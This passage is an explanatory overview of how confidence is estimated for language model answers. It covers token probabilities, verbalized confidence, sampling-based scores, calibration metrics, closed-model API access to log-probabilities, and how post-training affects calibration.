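# Verbalized, token-probability and semantic uncertainty in closed language models

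## Probability, confidence and calibration in language models

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject, but some answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers therefore try to pair each answer with a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. If the scores were reliable, a user could accept answers with high scores and check the rest.

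A confidence score can come from three sources. A token-probability score uses the probabilities that the model computed while generating the answer. Verbalized confidence is the confidence that the model states in its output, as a number ("90%") or a phrase ("fairly sure"), usually because the user asked for it. A semantic uncertainty score is based on how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. Many widely used models are closed, meaning that people can use them only through the maker's interface and cannot see the weights (the numbers learned in training) or the internal values. Makers often withhold token probabilities as well, so users must rely on verbalized confidence or compare repeated answers.

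### From logits to an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce, usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

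$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in which the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only the four tokens "all", "the", "your" and "that". The tokens' logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.5, so the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

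A decoding method then chooses the next token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Most systems instead sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would turn up in about a third of draws. The system adds the chosen token to the text and the model computes new logits for the longer text, so an early draw can change everything that follows. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

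A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. The system divides every logit by the temperature before it applies softmax. Low temperatures widen the gaps between logits and pile probability onto the leading token; high temperatures flatten the distribution. For the same four tokens:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
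| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Temperature 0 would mean division by zero, so software that offers it usually switches to greedy decoding. Even then, a commercial service may return different answers to the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists three reasons for this: the provider may process the prompt alongside different requests each time, small numerical differences can shift the probabilities before a token is selected, and the model version may change. Many systems also trim the distribution before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least *p*.

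The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose a model, asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, gives "Charles" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Darwin" 0.95. The two-token answer has probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Programs usually add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying (−0.223 − 0.051 = −0.274, and $e^{-0.274} \approx 0.76$). The logarithm of a token's or sequence's probability is its log-probability, or "logprob" in model interfaces. The product shrinks quickly with length, so a sequence of twenty tokens has a probability of only 0.12 even if each token has a probability of 0.9.

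### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The formula is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the four tokens at temperature 1, the terms are 0.44 × 0.82 = 0.36, 0.33 × 1.11 = 0.37, 0.15 × 1.90 = 0.28 and 0.08 × 2.53 = 0.20, which add up to 1.21 nats. Four equally likely tokens would give the maximum, ln 4 or 1.39 nats, and a distribution with everything on one token would give zero. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 brings the entropy of the example down to 0.93.

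The same formula applies to whole answers, with one term for each possible answer, but the sum has too many terms to compute directly. By Hydari and Iqbal's count, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different sequences of twenty tokens. Researchers therefore estimate the entropy from a handful of sampled answers.

### Producing an answer and being right

Training on text teaches a model to give high probability to the token that came next in that text. These probabilities therefore measure how likely the model is to *produce* certain words, whereas a user wants to know how likely the answer is to be *correct*. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observed that the log-probabilities of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, represent uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim. A claim can be worded in many ways, and each wording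 may have a low probability even when the claim is beyond doubt.

The gap between probability and correctness remains when wording plays no part. In one of their test questions, any prime number below 208 is a correct answer. A model that spread its answers evenly over the 46 such primes would produce each with a probability of about 2%. Conversely, a false sentence can be fluent. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the last. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) notes that in mathematical question answering, the tokens of the final answer can be highly likely when they follow a mistaken chain of reasoning.

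*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) formally distinguishes the distribution of a model's sampled answers, $g$, from the model's credence, $c$. The distribution $g$ groups answers with the same meaning, while $c$ is the probability the model would assign to each answer being correct if it had coherent beliefs. Sampling many answers and counting them estimates $g$. Treating these counts as confidence assumes that $g$ equals $c$, which work on repeated sampling usually leaves unstated. Asking the model about its answer avoids that assumption but assumes that the model's report about itself is accurate. Even a perfect estimate of $c$ would measure only the model's belief, which may be mistaken, so any score must be tested on questions with known answers to determine whether it tracks correctness.

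Researchers also traditionally divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or event itself, such as a question with several reasonable readings or a coin that hasn't been tossed, and more training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, and more data could reduce it. However, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found that popular formal definitions of the two contradict each other.

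### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers given confidence $p$ are correct. For example, four in five answers given 80% confidence should be right. A score discriminates if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, which Xiong and colleagues test as "failure prediction". A score can have either property without the other, as the following example will show with ten answers, six of them right, and invented confidences.

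| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. With each row of the table as a bin, ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.08, where zero is perfect. A variant, root-mean-square calibration error, squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root. The choice of bins affects the result. With all ten answers in a single bin, average confidence is 0.66, accuracy is 0.60, and the error drops to 0.06. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that such choices can change which of two methods scores better.

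The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer given with 0.9 confidence gets a penalty of 0.01, and a wrong one gets 0.81. The penalties for the ten answers total 2.18, so the score is their average, 0.218, and lower is better. Stating one's true confidence gives the lowest expected penalty under this rule. Someone who is right 70% of the time expects a penalty of 0.21 per answer from stating 0.7 and 0.25 from stating 0.9.

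In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score equals a reliability term, which measures miscalibration, minus a resolution term, which measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, plus a base-rate term, which depends only on overall accuracy. For the ten answers, this gives 0.010 − 0.032 + 0.240 = 0.218. Because the score combines calibration and discrimination, it does not show on its own which of them is at fault.

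AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The three right answers at 0.9 win 3.5 pairs each, the two at 0.7 win 2.5 each and the one at 0.3 wins 1, for a total of 16.5 out of 24, or 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

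Now discard the confidences and give every answer 0.6, the average accuracy. All ten fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the calibration error is exactly zero. All 24 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. This score has better calibration than the original and is useless for deciding which answers to check. The reverse fault is just as easy to construct, by giving 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one. With bins a tenth wide, the three sets of confidences compare as follows:

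| Confidences for the same ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.218 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.37 | 0.361 | 1.00 |

The third set scores very badly on two of the measures, yet a user who checked every answer with a confidence below 0.97 would catch every mistake. Its fault is also easier to repair than that of a constant confidence, because anyone with a sample of marked answers can replace 0.99 and 0.95 with the accuracy observed at each level. No such mapping can make a constant separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same confidence.

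Real models come close to the constant case. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six models on a task of guessing authors' ages, found that DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2, and carried almost no information about individual answers. Three other models in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, stated higher confidence when they were wrong than when they were right. Training against calibration error does not necessarily help. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

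Comparisons that report only calibration can therefore miss the difference that matters to a user. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbalized confidence, agreement among a model's outputs and a signal from inside the model. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart statistically, while agreement had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence. (The pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the ratio is a rough one.)

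Calibration also depends on both the score and the set of questions, as Matta and colleagues emphasize. A constant score of 0.6 has zero calibration error on a set where the model gets six in ten questions right, but an error of 0.3 on a harder set where it gets three in ten right. Good calibration on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on a hospital's or a law firm's questions.

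Rejection accuracy, the accuracy on the most confident X% of answers, is the most direct measure for someone who plans to discard doubtful answers. In the original set of ten, it is 75% for the top 40%, 71% for the top 70% and 60% for the whole set. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it over all cut-offs as the area under the rejection accuracy curve, or AURAC. AURAC shows what a user gains by rejecting answers, but it also depends on the model's overall accuracy, more so than AUROC does. A strong model with a poor confidence score can have a higher AURAC than a weak model with a good one, so AURAC is best for comparing confidence scores on the same model and questions.

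## What closed models reveal about their probabilities

A user can compute a token-probability score only if the maker's interface returns token probabilities. Chat apps show only text. Developers reach the same models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and some APIs can include log-probabilities in the reply. As of December 2026, the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't return log-probabilities, and a few smaller OpenAI models return them only when they answer without reasoning first.

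### What a log-probability request returns

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) explains the version of the feature that Google introduced in July 2025. A developer switches it on and chooses how many alternative tokens to list at each position, from 1 to 20. In Dong's example, Gemini 2.5 Flash has to classify a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. In the sample reply, the model's choice, "Neutral", has a log-probability of −0.0214, while "Positive" has −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. Raising *e* to each of these powers gives probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

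The three probabilities add up to about 0.99, so tokens that the reply does not list account for the remaining 1%, which hardly matters here. But where hundreds of words would fit, even 20 alternatives may leave out much of the probability, in which case a user can only approximate the entropy.

### Access in December 2026

OpenAI's current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text the model generates before its answer. Developers can set it to "none" on some models. OpenAI released its newest pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). In *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings from requests to either model, and to replace an effort of "none" with "low".

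The rule for the slightly older GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models depends on reasoning effort. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says to remove the same settings unless reasoning effort is "none", which implies that the models accept them at "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. OpenAI's API allows requests for up to 20 alternative tokens per position.

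Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and trying to turn this off returns an error. The baseline settings in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* include no option for log-probabilities, and developers must leave out temperature, top-p and top-k.

The best evidence for Google's models is a 2026 forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. J_Kvt found that log-probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash. Someone who appears to work for Google replied that this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. The reply does not cover Gemini 4, and access to log-probabilities on that model remains unconfirmed.

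The OpenAI and Anthropic rows below are based on documentation from late November and early December 2026. The Gemini 3 row is based on forum posts up to August.

| Model | Token probabilities | Alternatives per position | Custom temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | No | None | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | Up to 20 | With reasoning off |
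| Claude Fable 5.2 | No option listed | None | No |
| Gemini 3 models | No | None | Accepted in previews |
| Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

### Limits on sampling

The loss of the temperature setting is fairly recent. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* (April 2026), a developer reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had begun to reject any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default. AWS, which also sells access to Claude, lists the exact limits for Fable 5.2's predecessor in *Claude Fable 5.1*. Temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k is unavailable.

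These values are reasonable for sampling a question repeatedly. At temperature 1 the draws follow the model's own probabilities, and a top-p of 0.99 cuts off only the least likely tokens at each step. The restriction matters more for methods that take one low-temperature answer as the model's best guess and compare it with several answers drawn at temperature 1. On these models, the user has to use an ordinary sample or the most frequent answer as the best guess instead.

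An API may accept a temperature setting without applying it. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer could not tell whether GPT-5.1 and later models used the requested value or silently ignored it. A researcher who reports results "at temperature 0" on a closed model should therefore check that repeated answers become more alike as the temperature is lowered.

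### How access changed

OpenAI's first commercial API, which opened in 2020 with GPT-3, returned log-probabilities. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 without them, so Farquhar and colleagues used only sampled text in their GPT-4 experiments. OpenAI added log-probabilities to Chat Completions, the interface that served GPT-4, on December 15, 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before they answer, then reversed the trend. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A participant in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* observed that no reasoning model since o1-preview had offered log-probabilities, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, didn't either. The developer who started the thread had used GPT-4o's log-probabilities to judge how far to trust answers based on retrieved documents,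 which wasn't possible with GPT-5 mini.

GPT-5.1 restored access to log-probabilities in November 2025, at least in part. Developers found that they were available at its default reasoning effort, "none", although OpenAI had not announced this. Access to alternative tokens was inconsistent. One participant in the GPT-5.2 thread ran the same requests on four models. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per position, the most in that test, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced a server error for two or more. Later, GPT-5.4 handled a request for 20, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. These failures look like faults rather than policy, because the server returned a generic error, whereas a model that excludes log-probabilities normally returns a message to that effect.

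GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026 as its most capable model, does not let developers turn reasoning off, get log-probabilities or set a custom temperature. GPT-6 Sol, released on September 22, can still run with reasoning off, but GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, cannot. Developers who relied on token probabilities would have lost them by moving from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, which looked like a minor upgrade.

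Google's users had even less warning. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then failed with an error that the model did not support log-probabilities. One developer hoped Google would restore the feature quickly, but the later reply to J_Kvt suggests that it did not.

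Neither OpenAI's changelog entry for GPT-6 Astra nor the reply about Gemini includes a reason for withholding probabilities. Model makers do have a general motive, because the probabilities help others copy a model.

### Probabilities after hidden reasoning

If log-probabilities were restored to reasoning models, they would not mean what they did for GPT-3. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning, called a trace, and then generates an answer that depends on it. Users usually cannot read the whole trace. OpenAI returns it to developers in encrypted form. The developer who reported the temperature change also says that, since Claude Opus 4.7, Claude's thinking text has been hidden by default, with a summary available on request.

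Call the question $x$, the trace $r$ and the answer $a$. A log-probability attached to the answer would reflect $p(a \mid x, r)$, the chance of that answer after the one trace that the model happened to draw. The chance that the model gives the answer at all takes every possible trace into account:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Each term multiplies the chance of a trace by the chance of the answer after that trace.

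Suppose that a model works on an arithmetic problem and can follow only two traces. The first has a chance of 0.6 and leads to the answer 12. The second has a chance of 0.4, misreads a discount and leads to 15. After either trace the model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. The overall probability of 12 is

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

and that of 15 is 0.402. Yet in 99 runs out of 100 the user sees an answer with a probability of 0.99, whichever trace came before it.

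If 12 is correct, the model is right about 60% of the time, but its visible confidence is nearly always 0.99, which is almost 0.4 too high. Because this confidence barely varies, its AUROC is close to 0.5, and recalibrating it could not show in which runs the model had misread the discount.

The answer's distribution has an entropy of 0.67 nats before the model starts to reason and only 0.06 nats after either trace. The choice of trace therefore accounts for more than nine-tenths of the uncertainty, and the answer's token probability cannot reflect any of that share.

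The formula also holds for reasoning that the user can read, but then the user could at least look for the misread discount. When all the likely traces lead to the same answer, $p(a \mid x, r)$ and $p(a \mid x)$ are nearly equal, so the visible number does no harm. The user can't tell from a single run whether this is the case. The problem can arise in practice, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in Dong's example, can reason before it answers.

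OpenAI returns log-probabilities only with reasoning off, so there are no reasoning traces to sum over. But these probabilities describe the model when it answers immediately, and it may answer differently than it would with reasoning on. If a developer takes an answer from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning on and a probability with reasoning off, the two come from different distributions.

Developers can't reliably make even that comparison with Claude Fable 5.2. A prompt instruction to answer without thinking first usually worked with its predecessor, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

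### Working from text alone

A user who sees only the model's text can ask the model how confident it is or sample it repeatedly. Asking takes only a few tokens, and experiments are needed to show how well the stated confidence tracks correctness. In the arithmetic example, the model would state its confidence after generating one trace, so it could easily report high confidence in 15 if it had misread the discount.

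Repeated sampling estimates $p(a \mid x)$ directly. The user sends the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and counts the answers. Every run draws a new trace with probability $p(r \mid x)$ and then an answer, so the share of runs that end in 12 approaches 0.598 as the number of runs grows. The user needs neither the traces nor their probabilities. With few runs the estimate is rough. Its standard error is

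$$\sqrt{\frac{0.598 \times 0.402}{n}}$$

which comes to 0.155 for ten runs and 0.049 for a hundred.

In the example, log-probabilities would barely improve on counting answers. The user could average the probability that the model gave to 12 in each run instead of counting how often 12 came up, but this would only reduce the standard error for ten runs from 0.155 to 0.152. The gain is small because the reasoning trace has almost determined the answer by the time the probabilities appear. Log-probabilities help much more when the model answers without reasoning, because a single request then gives the probability of a one-token answer, which counting could only approximate.

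The drawback of sampling is the price. According to Rojas, OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same output price as Astra. If a hard question takes 2,000 output tokens, including the reasoning, one answer from Astra costs 8 cents and ten cost 80 cents. Ten from Sol cost 20 cents. These sums are small for a single medical or legal question, but sampling ten answers each time would multiply the bill of a service that handles millions of routine questions.

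Counting also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. The rule is trivial for the arithmetic problem, but if the question is why a contract is void, ten correct replies may use ten different wordings, and a program that compares them character by character would find no agreement.

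## Scores computed from token probabilities

When an interface returns token probabilities, the user has to turn them into one score per answer. Researchers commonly use five scores: the log-probability of the whole answer, that log-probability divided by the answer's length, the entropy over sampled answers, the probability of a multiple-choice letter, and P(True), the probability that the model labels a proposed answer true.

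### The log-probability of an answer

For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question $x$, the sequence log-probability is

$$\ln p(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Raising *e* to this power gives the probability that the model, sampled at temperature 1, produces exactly this string. Because this probability shrinks with length, long answers tend to score low whatever their content.

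The usual correction divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})$$

Raising *e* to this mean gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shapes a model's answers, uses this geometric mean as its length-normalized score. Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by the geometric mean.

Suppose a prompt asks for the name of the author of *The Origin of Species*, and the model answers "Charles Darwin" with token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95, as in the earlier example. A second prompt asks for a full sentence, and the model writes "The author of that famous book was the English naturalist Charles Darwin", which is twelve tokens if each word counts as one, each with a probability of 0.9. A different model writes the same sentence but is uncertain about the name, assigning 0.3 to "Charles"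 and 0.99 to each of the other eleven tokens.

| Answer | Sum of logs | Probability of the string | Mean log | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | −0.274 | 0.76 | −0.137 | 0.87 |
| Sentence, 0.9 throughout | −1.264 | 0.28 | −0.105 | 0.90 |
| Sentence, doubtful name | −1.315 | 0.27 | −0.110 | 0.90 |

Without normalization, the sentences appear far less certain than the bare name, although all three answers mean the same thing. With normalization, both sentences appear more certain than the name, even though the second model would have put something other than "Charles" in that position seven times out of ten. This happens because the eleven predictable words in the sentence mask the uncertainty about the name. Neither score distinguishes the two sentences.

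The geometric mean also isn't the probability of anything. If two possible answers have two tokens each and a probability of 0.49 each, their geometric means are both 0.7. These add up to 1.4, but the probabilities of different answers can't add up to more than 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume*, a 2026 paper on models that also handle images, likewise notes that a normalized value is no longer the probability with which the model samples a response.

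### Whether to normalize

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret length normalization as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. Whether this holds depends on the task. In their experiments with OPT, a family of open models from 2022, normalizing made a large difference on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage and the answers vary in length. It made no difference on TriviaQA, where most answers are a word or two.

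Translation is a good test because the length of a translation depends mainly on the length of the original. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that the quality of translations by Llama 3.1 8B hardly varied with length. But longer translations looked less certain by raw probability and more certain by perplexity, so normalizing by length had reversed the bias instead of removing it. To correct this, they fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, then subtract the prediction. Where quality does vary with length, as in arithmetic word problems, they use marked answers to fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and add that trend back.

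*TokUR* (2025) found that length normalization lowered the AUROC of the log-likelihood on all three sets of mathematical problems it tested. A baseline that ignored the probabilities and scored shorter solutions as more reliable was competitive. Hard problems need longer solutions and produce more mistakes, so a summed score works better because it also reflects length.

Because of this link, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, averaged over tokens to learn what the probabilities showed apart from length. Someone who only wants to catch mistakes has no reason to ignore length. They should try both forms on marked answers, along with length alone, which is easy to compute and needs no access to probabilities.

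### Predictive entropy

Predictive entropy is the entropy over whole answers. Researchers estimate it by drawing $m$ answers $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(m)}$ and averaging their negative log-probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_a p(a \mid x)\ln p(a \mid x) \approx -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln p(a^{(k)} \mid x)$$

The score applies to the question as a whole. It can identify questions on which the model spreads its probability widely across answers, but it cannot show which of two conflicting answers is right.

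Suppose five draws for the name-only prompt give "Charles Darwin" four times, with a probability of 0.76, and "Darwin" once, with a probability of 0.15. The estimated entropy is (4 × 0.274 + 1.897) / 5, or 0.60 nats. The single unlikely draw accounts for almost two-thirds of it, which is why Kuhn and colleagues warn that rare sentences make such estimates unstable. Both answers name the same man, so the entropy comes only from differences in wording.

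*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) divides each sequence's log-probability by the sequence's length before averaging, so that translations and speech transcripts of different lengths can be compared. It also describes an estimator that averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over all positions. This estimator can vary less when there are few samples because it also uses the probabilities of tokens that were not sampled.

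Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 answers per question and found that entropy was lower on trivia questions that the model answered correctly. On programming problems, entropy predicted correctness less well as models grew. The larger models solved more problems and often wrote several different correct programs for the same problem, so varied answers no longer meant that the model couldn't solve it.

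### The probability of a letter

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these difficulties. The prompt lists the options with letters and ends where the model must give one, so the answer is a single token. If $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability of letter $k$ as the next token, a user can rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\sum_{j \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(j \mid x)}$$

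This is the probability that the model picks option $k$, given that it picks one of the four. Length and paraphrase play no part.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full.

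Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration, and the models chose it too rarely. The probability of an option's letter therefore shows how that option compares with the others listed, but it is much weaker evidence that the option is true, which is what a user needs to know about an open-ended answer.

### P(True)

P(True) brings the single-token format to open-ended answers. Kadavath and colleagues first sampled an answer at temperature 1. They then put the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read off the probability of "(A)":

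$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{“(A)”} \mid x, a, \text{true-or-false question})$$

Strictly, this is the probability that the model *says* the answer is true, which need not match the chance that it is.

In a second version, the model also sees alternative answers. The researchers sampled five answers, listed them all in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asked the model to judge one. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model judges James Monroe. Jefferson, the correct answer, appears twice, so the model can compare Monroe with him and also gets a hint of how often it produces each name.

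The alternatives clearly helped on arithmetic, trivia and filling in a missing word. They helped less on programming and on mathematical word problems with written solutions, where each sample is long. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the gap widened with model size.

Calibration depended on the examples in the prompt. With a fixed set of six handwritten examples, the 52-billion-parameter model separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and nearly all its arithmetic answers scored above 0.5. With 20 examples from the task itself, calibration was good. The extra examples improved calibration more than AUROC.

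These results did not transfer easily to other models. When Kuhn and colleagues rebuilt the method on OPT models of up to 30 billion parameters, with ten examples in the prompt instead of 20, it did far worse than their own measure of disagreement in meaning. The smaller models and shorter prompts may explain part of the difference.

The method needs two requests per answer, or six with the alternatives. If an interface hides token probabilities, a user can ask the true-or-false question several times and count the replies, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did in *Just Ask for Calibration*.

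### What post-training does to the scores

Most of the good results above come from base models, but the models people use have also gone through post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example replies, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it learns to produce replies that people prefer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training worsens calibration. It plots the model's probabilities for the answer letters against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match significantly worse. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of log-probabilities in Llama-2-70B, an open model whose base and chat versions are both public.

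Neither comparison shows whether the training or the chat format is the cause. A chat model normally receives text with markers separating the user's turns from its own, while a base model receives plain text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two causes by testing six open models on MMLU in three ways: the base version, the instruction-tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned version in chat format. The table gives the expected calibration error for letter probabilities and for P(True).

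| Model | Letter, base | Letter, tuned | Letter, tuned + chat | P(True), base | P(True), tuned | P(True), tuned + chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
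| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

For letter probabilities, training accounts for 0.131 of the average increase in error and the chat format for 0.027. Accuracy rose from 68% to 72% with training and to 73% in chat format, even as the probabilities became a worse guide to the models' mistakes. The increase in error ranges from a near doubling in Llama 3.1 70B to a sevenfold rise in Gemma 3 4B. The chat format made P(True) worse in three models and better in three.

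The study also found an "ownership bias". The researchers showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then measured its confidence in that answer. Average P(True) on MMLU was 0.158 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and the calibration error was 0.098 higher. Stated confidence shifted even more, by 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. Only one of the four options on an MMLU question is correct, so confidence in them should total 100%. For answers framed as the model's own, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked.

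GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, also showed the bias, with P(True) 0.076 higher for its own answers. A user can therefore improve calibration just by pasting the answer into a new message as if someone else had written it. But the shift affected right and wrong answers alike, so correcting it does not help to tell them apart.

### Why post-training has this effect

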